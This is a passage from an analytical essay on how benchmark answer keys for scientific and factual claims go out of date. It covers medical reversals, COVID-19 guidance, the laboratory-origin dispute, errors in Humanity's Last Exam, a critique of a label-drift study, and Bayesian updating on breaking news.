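In this example, a tester who writes "supported" after one small positive study is wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Waiting for a second study helps a lot, but the second study often doesn't find the same effect. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, published its attempt to repeat 100 psychology experiments. About 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Some of the repeats may have missed real effects, so the findings they failed to reproduce aren't necessarily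 false.

Journals can also retract papers. They retracted more than 10,000 in 2023, a record at the time, but that was only around one paper in 500. Most wrong findings therefore stay in the literature without a warning. A retraction doesn't prove that the claim is false either, since a journal may retract a fraudulent trial of a drug that honest trials show to work.

Models that can't search the web rarely know about retractions. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly answered "not retracted" for 82% to 88% of them. They made only 28 false claims of retraction about 34,070 other articles, but a model that always answered "not retracted" would have made none. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026)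 illustrates the result with a small open model that confidently answers a question without accounting for later corrections to the research.

### How often medicine changes its answer

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to find medical practices that bring no net benefit. Of 1,344 articles on a medical practice, 27% tested one that doctors already used, according to Advisory Board (2013). HospiMedica reports that the existing practice did no better than a lesser treatment in 146 of those 363 tests (40.2%), while 138 (38%) confirmed the practice and the rest were inconclusive.

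Advisory Board took this to mean that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective, but the study can't show that. Researchers seldom run a large trial of a treatment nobody doubts, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results, so the 40% applies only to practices that someone had a reason to test and that one journal chose to publish on.

Systematic reviews, which pool all the good studies on a question, change their conclusions too. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected reviews by Cochrane, the best-known organisation that produces them. They found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them, or 33%. They also published the totals for the old and new labels, from which one can work out the direction of the changes:

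| Change of verdict | Questions | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| From "not enough information" to supported or refuted | 237 | 46% |
| From supported or refuted to "not enough information" | 160 | 31% |
| From supported to refuted, or the reverse | 115 | 22% |

Complete reversals are fairly rare, occurring in 7.5% of the questions Cochrane revisited. More often, an open question got an answer, or an answer turned out to rest on too little evidence. A test that offers only "true" and "false" can't record either kind of change.

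These rates don't apply to all medical questions, because another 12,122 reviews had never been updated, and reviewers are presumably more likely to return to a question when new studies appear. GPT-4o mini assigned the first set of labels. Two annotators later corrected all 512 "changed" labels, but they didn't check every "unchanged" label.

### Do models repeat superseded advice?

Vladika and colleagues put the 512 questions to eight models, all released by January 2025, and had them answer from memory. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time, and the team concluded that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. But random choice among the three labels would give the outdated one 33% of the time. The models' macro-F1 against the newest labels was 0.26 to 0.35, also about what guessing would get. Some models cited decade-old reviews, so outdated knowledge probably explains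 part of the result, but most of the answers seem to reflect knowledge of neither verdict.

Newer models do much better when they are given the new guideline. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 92%, but included every part of the new recommendation in only 78%.

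The team stresses the 20-point gap between recognising a change and fully applying it. Some gap is almost inevitable, because a model can hardly apply a change in full without recognising it. Many of the shortfalls were minor omissions, but others mattered more, such as leaving out which patients a treatment suits. Two clinicians reviewed a selected sample of 300 replies and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong. Replies that simply repeated old advice were less common, making up 5.9% of those from Qwen3-4B, the small open model the team studied most closely.

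*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were only 25% to 54% as accurate when asked what a guideline had advised in an earlier year as they were on current guidelines. A label for a past date may therefore be much harder for a model to match than a label for today.

### Masks and airborne spread

Health officials sometimes gave advice on COVID-19 with more confidence than the evidence supported, and sometimes took months to catch up with it. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying masks, saying that they were not effective in preventing the general public from catching the virus and that health workers needed them. On 28 March the World Health Organization (WHO) posted as a fact that COVID-19 was not airborne and that the virus travelled mostly in droplets that soon fall to the ground.

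The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began recommending cloth masks on 3 April 2020, as evidence grew that people without symptoms could spread the virus. The WHO recommended them on 5 June for places where the virus was widespread and people couldn't keep apart. In May the CDC had described a choir practice in Washington State after which 53 of the 61 people present had confirmed or probable COVID-19, which is hard to explain by falling droplets alone. In July, 239 scientists urged health bodies to recognise airborne spread, and the WHO conceded it couldn't rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. By May 2021 both organisations described inhaling the virus as an ordinary way to catch it.

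Trials of masks were less conclusive. In a Danish trial published in November 2020, 1.8% of people advised to wear masks caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. A much larger trial in Bangladesh found about 9% fewer confirmed infections with symptoms in villages where organisers promoted masks. A Cochrane review concluded in January 2023 that masks in the community probably made little or no difference. In March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief objected to reports that the review had shown masks don't work, and called its results inconclusive.

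Here is a fair set of labels for each date:

| Date | "The virus can spread through the air across a room" | "Asking the public to wear masks reduces infections" |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence |
| July 2020 | Supported by moderate evidence | Plausible, with weak evidence |
| May 2021 | Supported by strong evidence | Plausible, with weak evidence |
| March 2023 | Supported by strong evidence | Weak evidence for a small benefit |

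In March 2020, the best available answer to whether the COVID-19 virus was airborne was that nobody yet knew, but a tester who used the WHO's position as the answer key would have marked a model wrong for saying so.

### The laboratory-origin hypothesis

People in this dispute often treated several different claims as one. On 15 September 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan told Fox News that the virus was made in a laboratory and that the Chinese government had released it intentionally. The next day, Funke (2020) rated the first claim "Pants on Fire" for PolitiFact in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, on the grounds that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation.

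Some of the experts quoted in the article were less certain. A WHO spokeswoman called an animal origin "probable, likely", and Anthony Fauci said the evidence leaned very strongly against deliberate manipulation. Funke also noted that none of this ruled out the accidental escape of a virus that researchers were studying.

Yan's own paper was much easier to judge. Timberg (2021) reports in *How Li-Meng Yan’s challenged claims about China and covid went viral* that scientists at several American universities found the paper deeply flawed, and that an MIT Press journal published critical reviews within ten days.

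On 14 May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained viable explanations. Three days later, PolitiFact removed its fact-check of Yan's claim from its database, explaining that other scientists now disputed the assertion that nobody could have manipulated the virus. It called the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute" rather than true.

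PolitiFact handled similar articles differently. *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (PolitiFact, 2020), about a claim that scientists had engineered the virus, stayed online with a note about the dispute. Kim's *No, Dr. Anthony Fauci did not fund research tied to COVID-19 ‘creation’* (2021) also stayed online with a note, and its "False" rating did not change. A researcher who downloaded the archive in June 2021 could therefore have found a verdict on one engineering claim but not on another.

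In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that COVID-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but the group couldn't rule out a laboratory leak because China hadn't shared the information it needed.

| Date | "Scientists engineered the virus" | "The virus escaped from a laboratory" | "Yan's paper proves that the virus is man-made" |
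|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Probably false | Not enough evidence | False |
| May 2021 | Unsupported and in dispute | Not enough evidence | False |
| June 2025 | Unsupported | Not enough evidence | False |

The fair label for the claim of a laboratory escape was the same on all three dates. Over that period, the idea went from a fringe theory to one that intelligence agencies took seriously, but the evidence changed much less than public confidence did.

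### Wrong answers in a science exam

Labels can also be wrong on subjects with no political dispute. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that academics wrote to test AI models. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-search agent and outside experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

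The exam's makers probably made this worse by accepting only questions that leading models got wrong. This favours mislabelled questions, as it probably did in *SimpleQA Verified*. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and all of those got through, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. Expert review afterwards would have removed some of them.

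The benchmark's makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, replied in *Nature* with *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers overall, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, the 18% rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. They argue that a second reviewer often knows of an old paper the first missed. Some questions also draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which no literature search would find, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

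The point about several reviewers is good. The other two defences fit poorly with the makers' statement that every question on the exam has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If only the person who ran the experiment can confirm an answer, the claim isn't settled enough to score. Even the lower figure matters now that models are much stronger, because a perfect model would lose about 15 points to disputed answers. The makers have promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

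Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked every question in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 questions, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain, noting what kind of expert could resolve each uncertain one. On items with a repaired question or answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and it overtook Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The repairs may inflate models' scores somewhat, because the team used models' answers to help find faults and suggest corrections, though human experts made the final decisions. Keeping the 689 uncertain questions separate seems better than deleting them or forcing an answer.

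### When a mathematical problem stops being open

Even in mathematics, an answer key can become outdated overnight. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a polytope, where "short" means that the number of steps is at most some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. According to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, specialists disagreed about whether it was true, and most wouldn't have bet either way. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a disproof, which the proof-checking program Lean had verified.

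If a test asked whether the conjecture was true, the right label was "unknown" on 23 November and "no" the next day. The label changed because people learned that the conjecture was false, as it had always been. A model that answered "no" on the 23rd was correct by luck, and a tester who wants models to answer "unknown" when nobody knows the answer should have marked it wrong.

Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI also released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, another famous open problem, on the same day. The label for the sunflower conjecture changed from "unknown" to "yes".

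Questions about the best result so far go out of date in the same way. Suppose a test asks for the smallest number of colours that might be enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer was five until OpenAI's models proved that five aren't enough, and now it is six. As of 7 October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists that result among 103 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields. It also marks the groups that have a Lean proof, which has no equivalent in medicine, so testers know when they can change a label at once.

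Models don't always recognise an open question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked models about topics nobody had studied. Answers implied that earlier research existed for 19% of plausible questions and 1% of nonsensical ones. Open questions are therefore worth including in a test, as long as someone checks shortly before each round that they are still open.

### Three ways to write the label

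Testers can label a scientific claim by copying a consensus statement, by grading the strength of the evidence, or by asking for a forecast and scoring it later. The question of whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children, from the data of Vladika and colleagues, shows how these methods differ. In 2011 a Cochrane review concluded that only large, properly randomised trials could answer it. The 2019 update found that antibiotics may reduce the risk, but that the benefit may be small and bacteria may become more resistant.

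| Rule | 2011 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus statement | Not enough evidence | Supported |
| Graded evidence | Open, because the trials were inadequate | Weak evidence for a small benefit, with a risk of resistance |
| Forecast | The model gives a probability that the next review will find a benefit | The forecast resolves as "yes", so a model that gave 60% gets a squared penalty of 0.16 |

Consensus statements are easy to use and easy for anyone to check. But a tester who relies on them measures agreement with an institution, even when the institution is wrong. A developer who had trained a model on the WHO's statements in spring 2020 would have taught it to deny that COVID-19 spreads through the air.

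Grades describe the evidence better than a consensus label does. On a scale from 0 (strongly refuted) to 4 (strongly supported), the 2019 evidence might get a 3. A reply that calls the benefit proven and a reply that calls the question open would each miss by one step. Under the consensus label, the first gets full marks and the second gets none, although neither describes the evidence accurately. But raters have to agree on the grade, and "weak" and "moderate" leave more room for their existing beliefs than "true" and "false" do. PolitiFact and Snopes often differed over neighbouring grades even when they agreed on the facts.

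With forecasts, nobody has to judge unfinished evidence, but many would never resolve. About 89% of the Cochrane questions in the data had only one review, and the antibiotics question took eight years, by which time nobody would still be using the model. Someone also has to announce the result, so the tester still relies on an authority. Forecasts work best when an answer is due soon, such as when a large trial's results are expected within a year.

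For most scientific claims, grades seem the best of the three. A tester could reserve plain "true" and "false" for claims that have strong evidence from several independent teams and have survived at least one fresh review. Under that rule, a tester could have labeled the claim of airborne spread by mid-2021, but still couldn't label the claim of a laboratory escape.

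## How quickly do labels go out of date, and how much do scores suffer?

Many labels go out of date unnoticed, without a famous proof or a new medical guideline to give testers a reason to change them. Jiang and colleagues tried to count such labels in five popular tests that their makers had not systematically updated: TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware.

SelfAware, the test mentioned earlier, lists China as the world's most populous country. *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country*, a United Nations brief (Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth, 2023), projected that India would pass China in April 2023. SelfAware came out in May 2023, so its label was probably already wrong when it was published. Its makers had taken questions from older datasets, so a test's labels can be older than its publication date suggests.

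The date of the change is uncertain too. India had last held a census in 2011, and Hertog and colleagues describe their date as approximate and subject to revision, so a careful tester could have defended either label in spring 2023.

### How they looked for outdated labels

Jiang and colleagues first used Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, to pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. The model judged each question three times, and they took the majority verdict. When three people labelled 150 questions as a check, the model had found every time-sensitive one. The published figures imply that about one in six of the questions it flagged wasn't time-sensitive.

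The team then looked up current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. They searched Wikipedia first and had GPT-4o-mini extract the answer, but this worked for only 22% of the questions. For the rest, Qwen split each question into two to four smaller ones, ran up to 15 Google searches, stopping once it rated the evidence sufficient, and wrote an answer.

Finally, eight models answered the questions, and a model judge decided which answers stated the same fact. For each question, let g be the gold label, w the current answer from the web and m the model's answer. With N time-sensitive questions, the three measures are:

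Dataset Drift Score = (questions where g ≠ w) / N

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (questions where m = w but m ≠ g) / N

Temporal Alignment Gap = (questions where m = w) / N − (questions where m = g) / N

The drift score measures how many labels are outdated. The misleading rate measures how often a model loses a point for giving a current answer. The gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the old labels, so it is positive when the old labels understate the model's accuracy.

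Here is an invented test with labels from 2018, scored in July 2025:

| Question | Gold label | Current answer | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most populous country? | China | India | India | Current, but marked wrong |
| British prime minister? | Theresa May | Keir Starmer | Keir Starmer | Current, but marked wrong |
| Number of known moons of Saturn? | 62 | 274 | 62 | Outdated, but marked right |
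| US president? | Donald Trump | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Wrong either way |
| Tallest building? | Burj Khalifa | Burj Khalifa | Burj Khalifa | Right either way |

Three of the five labels are outdated, so the drift score is 60%. Two of the model's answers are current but were marked wrong under the old labels, so the misleading rate is 40%. The model scores 40% on the old labels and 60% on the current answers, a gap of 20 points. The gap is smaller than the misleading rate because the model also gained a point under the old labels for an outdated answer about Saturn.

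The label for the US president was wrong from 2021 to early 2025 and then became right again, so checking it on a single date can't reveal both changes.

### The published results

| Test | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24% | 10–24% |
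| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28% | 11–22% |

According to these figures, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive labels no longer matched the web. GPT-4o-mini had the highest misleading rate, on Natural Questions, where 24% of its answers to time-sensitive questions were current but marked wrong. The alignment gap was positive in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test.

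BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions, each with a passage to read. Jiang and colleagues tested models on it with and without the passages. Adding the passages moved GPT-4o-mini's gap from +4 points, meaning it agreed with the web slightly more than with the old labels, to −15. The gap also fell for six of the other seven models and hardly changed for Llama 2.

When a model switches from the current answer to the old one on a yes/no question, it stops matching the web and starts matching the label, so each switch counts twice. GPT-4o-mini's 19-point fall therefore means the passages made it switch to the old answer on roughly 10% of the time-sensitive questions. This is a fault in the test more than in the model, since BoolQ was designed to test reading and a model that follows the passage is answering as intended.

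The same thing can happen when a chatbot retrieves an old page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) adds one outdated document to questions about medicine, law, software and platform policy, and reports that such documents can override correct answers. Some of its prompts call the outdated document the "most current" one, so that wording may cause part of the effect.

### Two drift scores that don't add up

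The highest and lowest drift scores are probably both mistakes. BoolQ's 63.78% and Natural Questions' 24.19% are the same, to two decimal places, as Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on current answers in those tests. Someone may have copied them from the wrong table.

GPT-4o-mini's results on BoolQ show that the 64% figure for outdated labels is too high. The web matched 77.8% of the model's answers, including 17.1% that did not match the label. The other 60.7% matched both, so the label and the web agree on those questions, and at most 39% of the labels can be outdated. At least 30% are outdated, because that share of answers matched only the web or only the label.

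The same calculation for Natural Questions gives a minimum of 35%, well above the published 24%. The calculation assumes that the judge compared answers consistently, which it didn't always do. A few inconsistent judgments could explain why SelfAware's published figure is also about a point below its minimum, but inconsistency is unlikely to explain gaps of 11 and 24 points.

The published range of 24% to 64% is therefore unreliable at both ends. TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SelfAware have drift scores of 28% to 37%. BoolQ's score should be between 30% and 39%, and Natural Questions' should be at least 35%. About a third of the time-sensitive labels appear outdated, though this figure isn't corrected for errors in the retrieved answers.

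### When the retrieved answer is wrong

The drift score treats the answer the search finds as correct. Jiang and colleagues had people check 105 of the retrieved answers and found that 89.5% were accurate. A wrong retrieved answer usually differs from the gold label, so it makes a correct label look outdated.

The earlier formula for correcting a grader's reported error rate works here too, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges. Suppose that a share e of the retrieved answers is wrong, that each wrong answer makes a good label look outdated, and that the search never misses a label that really is outdated. If the observed drift is D, the true drift is

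(D − e) / (1 − e)

With an error rate e of 10.5%, the true drift would be about 15% for the lowest published drift score, 24%, and about 30% for TriviaQA's 37%. These estimates are rough because a sample of 105 is compatible with error rates from about 6% to 18%. Over that range, an observed drift of 24% could mean a true drift anywhere between 7% and 19%.

The search could also miss outdated labels. Qwen was instructed to accept evidence as sufficient even if it was "not the most recent", and to reject old evidence only if it was more than a decade out of date, so an old page that repeats the old label would hide a real change. The check on 105 answers may not have caught this, because it may have tested only whether answers reflected the retrieved evidence. The paper describes it that way in one place, but elsewhere says it tested whether answers were factually correct.

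Some labels may also have been wrong from the start, and a drift score counts any such errors as ageing. In the published peer reviews, Jiang and colleagues defend their findings with a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The gold label is yes, but viewers can now watch for free with adverts. But the passage they quote describes ITV Hub+, a paid service for people who want to avoid adverts, which suggests the ordinary version was free all along.

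### What the reviewers objected to

One reviewer mainly objected that the headline figures cover only the time-sensitive questions. If those make up 10% of a test and the misleading rate is 20%, outdated labels lower the model's score on the whole test by two points (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). The reviewer multiplied the published drift scores by each test's share of time-sensitive questions and found that outdated labels ranged from 0.8% of TriviaQA to 8.8% of BoolQ. With the corrected drift score, the BoolQ figure falls to between 4% and 5%.

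The same multiplication shows how much GPT-4o-mini's score suffered:

| Test | Points lost for current answers | Net loss, after subtracting points gained for outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| BoolQ | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Natural Questions | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| SelfAware | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Jiang and colleagues replied that calculating the bias over the whole test understates it, since only time-sensitive questions can go out of date. That is a fair objection when judging how well a test measures current knowledge, but comparing total scores requires the smaller, whole-test figures. The paper's appendix uses the same calculation to adjust the models' accuracy.

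Other reviewers objected that models did nearly all the work, with few human checks, and that the paper offers no remedy. The reliance on models matters more than the reviews suggest, because GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B wrote the current answers and were also among the eight models tested. If GPT-4o-mini made the same mistake when extracting an answer and when taking the test, the mistake would count as a current answer that the old label had unfairly marked wrong.

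Jiang and colleagues single out these two models for their high misleading rates and suggest that newer models are affected more. Release dates don't support this well, because Llama 3.1 8B came out in the same month as GPT-4o-mini and had a lower rate on every test. Part of the difference could come from shared mistakes, and part from GPT-4o-mini knowing more. Running the search again with models that aren't being tested would help separate these two explanations.

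The automatic search would at least be a cheap way to flag labels for people to recheck. Checking 798 questions cost $49.53, about six cents each, compared with $7.50 per claim for the human raters in the Japanese study.

### Why better models may suffer more

The study tested eight models, all released in 2023 or 2024. None was a large model or a reasoning model, and none searched the web when answering. Seven were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Today's chatbots are more likely to give the current answer, and so to be marked wrong when the label is outdated. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, live web search raised the accuracy of all ten models to between 84% and 95%, even though some questions were designed so that the easiest answer to find online was outdated or from another country.

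Suppose that 3% of a test's labels are outdated, and that a model's true accuracy is the same on those questions as on the rest. Ignoring any points for outdated answers, its score would be:

| True accuracy | Score on the old labels | Points lost | Share of recorded errors caused by old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.9% | 2.1 | 7% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 2.7 | 21% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 3.0 | 75% |

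The loss in points grows only slightly, but faults in the test come to cause most of the recorded errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a similar result from cleaning a set of older tests. On most of them, wrong labels and bad questions caused the majority of leading models' recorded errors. Outdated labels were only some of these faults.

A better model doesn't always lose more points to outdated labels, though. If it can't search and its training data end before the fact changed, it will confidently give the old answer and be marked correct. A model that has memorised the published answers will also give the old answer and be marked correct.

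### Can old labels change a ranking?

They can, and an example is already in the published tables. These are two models' scores on BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, without the passages:

| | Old labels | Current answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1% | 63.8% |

Llama leads Qwen by 11 points on the old labels but trails it by 6 on the current answers. Over the whole of BoolQ, changing the labels would shift the gap between the two models by about 2.4 points. That is enough to reverse the order of close competitors but not to put a weak model ahead of a strong one. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) makes the same point about a different task, where a few percent of wrong labels can determine the order of the leading systems when they are within a point of each other.

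Correcting labels seems to change overall rankings less than scores. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image recognition, found that accepting extra correct answers raised the best model's accuracy by eight points, but about 5% of the pairs of models swapped places in the ranking (a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings).

A wrong label is wrong for every model, so some of the error cancels out when two models are compared. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of how well models judge the efficiency of code, estimates that treating label errors as separate for each model overstates the uncertainty in the gap between two models by a factor of two to three. This is less reassuring for outdated labels, which take points from models that give the current answer and award them to models that give the old one.

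*Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) tested ageing directly with 203 questions about LangChain, a software library. It compared how well 14 search models found relevant documents in collections from October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's own documentation shrank by 67% in that year, but documents in the newer collection, many from related projects, still fully supported the original answers to all but one question. Depending on the measure, the correlation (tau) between the models' rankings on the two collections was 0.69 to 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings.

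The result is encouraging for tests of search, but it doesn't show that the answers were still right. The key facts came from the original answers, so a method that programmers had abandoned would count as supported if a page described it.

### Why people keep using old tests

Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each received more than 1,000 citations in 2024, according to Jiang and colleagues. Researchers still use both. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (November 2026) measures factuality by exact match with the answers in TriviaQA and Natural Questions. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on a new family of small models, compares them with other open models on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

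Researchers keep using outdated labels partly because it is convenient. *TriEval* (2026) describes TruthfulQA as one of the most reliable tests of factual accuracy and notes that it is free and that a standard software library downloads it automatically. Comparison with earlier work is probably a stronger reason. A researcher who corrects the labels can no longer compare new scores directly with published ones and has to persuade other researchers to switch to the corrected version.

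For some purposes, an old test is good enough. If only 0.8% of TriviaQA's labels are outdated, they can hardly explain a ten-point difference between two models. Outdated labels also affect both scores about equally when a researcher tests the same model before and after a change in its training, unless the change gives the model newer information or access to search. Then a real improvement can lower the score.

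### Measuring how fast labels expire

The five drift scores don't show how quickly labels expire. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA both have a drift score of 37%, but TriviaQA was eight years old at the time and TruthfulQA was between three and four. If each test's labels expired at a constant rate from publication, TruthfulQA's would be expiring at least twice as fast as TriviaQA's. That difference in rates could also come from the mix of topics, or from labels that were already old when the tests were published.

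Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. The classes are a model's estimates rather than observed changes, and people chose the same class for 76% of a sample. Piryani and colleagues also note that the rate of change can itself vary over time. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change daily during the Games but not at all between them.

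Counting edits to a reference work would overstate how quickly labels go out of date. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found that the opening sentence of a Wikipedia article lasted a median of 46 days before someone replaced it, but most people's dates of birth and most countries' capitals didn't change in that time. In *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018), only eight (4%) of the 204 Cochrane reviews with an updated main analysis reported a changed conclusion.

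To measure how quickly labels expire, researchers would draw a random sample of questions on each topic, confirm that every label is correct on the starting date, and recheck them all at regular intervals. They would need to record why each label changed, because correcting an old mistake doesn't count as an expiry. For example, in *Wikidated 1.0* (2021), a dataset of every edit to the database Wikidata, an editor may have deleted a fact years after the entry was created either because the world changed or because the fact was wrong all along.

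The yearly expiry rate is the number of expired labels divided by the total time researchers observed the labels before they expired or the study ended. Suppose researchers follow 200 questions about officeholders for two years, and 60 labels expire, after one year on average. The 140 surviving labels add 280 years of observation and the 60 expired ones add 60, so the rate is 60/340, or about 0.18 per year. At a constant rate, half the labels would be outdated after about four years.

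A constant rate is a poor assumption for officeholders because many of them change on election day. Researchers should therefore publish the full curve for each topic as well as the average. They would need about 250 questions per topic to estimate a 20% yearly loss to within five points, or 2,500 for ten topics. At six cents a question, one automatic pass over all 2,500 would cost about $150, but people would still have to check every apparent change and a sample of the labels that seemed unchanged.

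## Can a model be trained to respect established facts and still accept new ones?

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced the capture on social media a few hours later, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. A little before 9 am Eastern time, Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the search product Perplexity why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It used the free versions of the first three, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and attributed the "confusion" to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, as Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also denied the capture, while Claude and Gemini answered correctly.

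A chatbot that accepted everything it read that day would also have done badly, because Maduro's capture was real but some images of the aftermath were fake. PolitiFact found AI-generated pictures and videos, including a picture of soldiers in fatigues escorting him. The agents who really escorted him weren't in fatigues.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). On 5 January it put Wired's question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches. Searching takes time and money, and chatbot companies use automated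 systems to determine which questions need it. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing effort on it.

The two diagnoses are compatible. The old cutoff explains why ChatGPT's stored information was out of date, and a missing search would explain why nothing corrected it. The Tow Center's diagnosis is more useful, since a developer can make a chatbot search more often without retraining it. But one correct answer two days later is weak evidence of what went wrong on the first morning, because by then there was far more coverage to find and OpenAI might have adjusted the product. Neither diagnosis explains why ChatGPT gave a confident denial instead of stating that it had no information after September 2024.

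### How much evidence should change the answer?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, describes how evidence should change a belief:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the US has captured a foreign president this week. A user who mentions the capture might be joking, mistaken or testing the model, so the user's word gets a ratio of only 5 to 1. A report from a reliable news agency gets 100 to 1.

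| Evidence | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The user's word | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| One reliable report | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Two independent reliable reports | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Both reports and the user's word | 50 to 1 | 98% |

The model shouldn't accept the claim on the user's word alone, but it should accept it if two independent reports support it. But if the second outlet copied the first, the odds stay near 1 to 10, no matter how many other sites repeat the story.

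The same rule protects established facts. If the odds that gravity departs from the textbook law start at 1 to a billion, two such reports raise them only to 1 to 100,000. Respecting old facts and accepting new ones therefore require the same skill of giving each piece of evidence its proper weight.

If the odds that a surprising claim is true are 1 to 200, denying it is right 200 times out of 201. A test that draws such claims at random would barely penalise a model for denying all of them, even though the one true claim might be the biggest news of the month. The sensible response to a question like Wired's is to search, because a few seconds of searching could raise the probability that the claim is true from 0.5% to 98%.

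The calculation also needs a starting probability above zero, since zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models don't reliably distinguish improbable events from impossible ones, and seem to rely on how typical an event is and how closely its words are related. A model that treats "the US has captured a president" as impossible will dismiss reliable reports of it as well as unreliable ones.

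### What the labelling rule rewards

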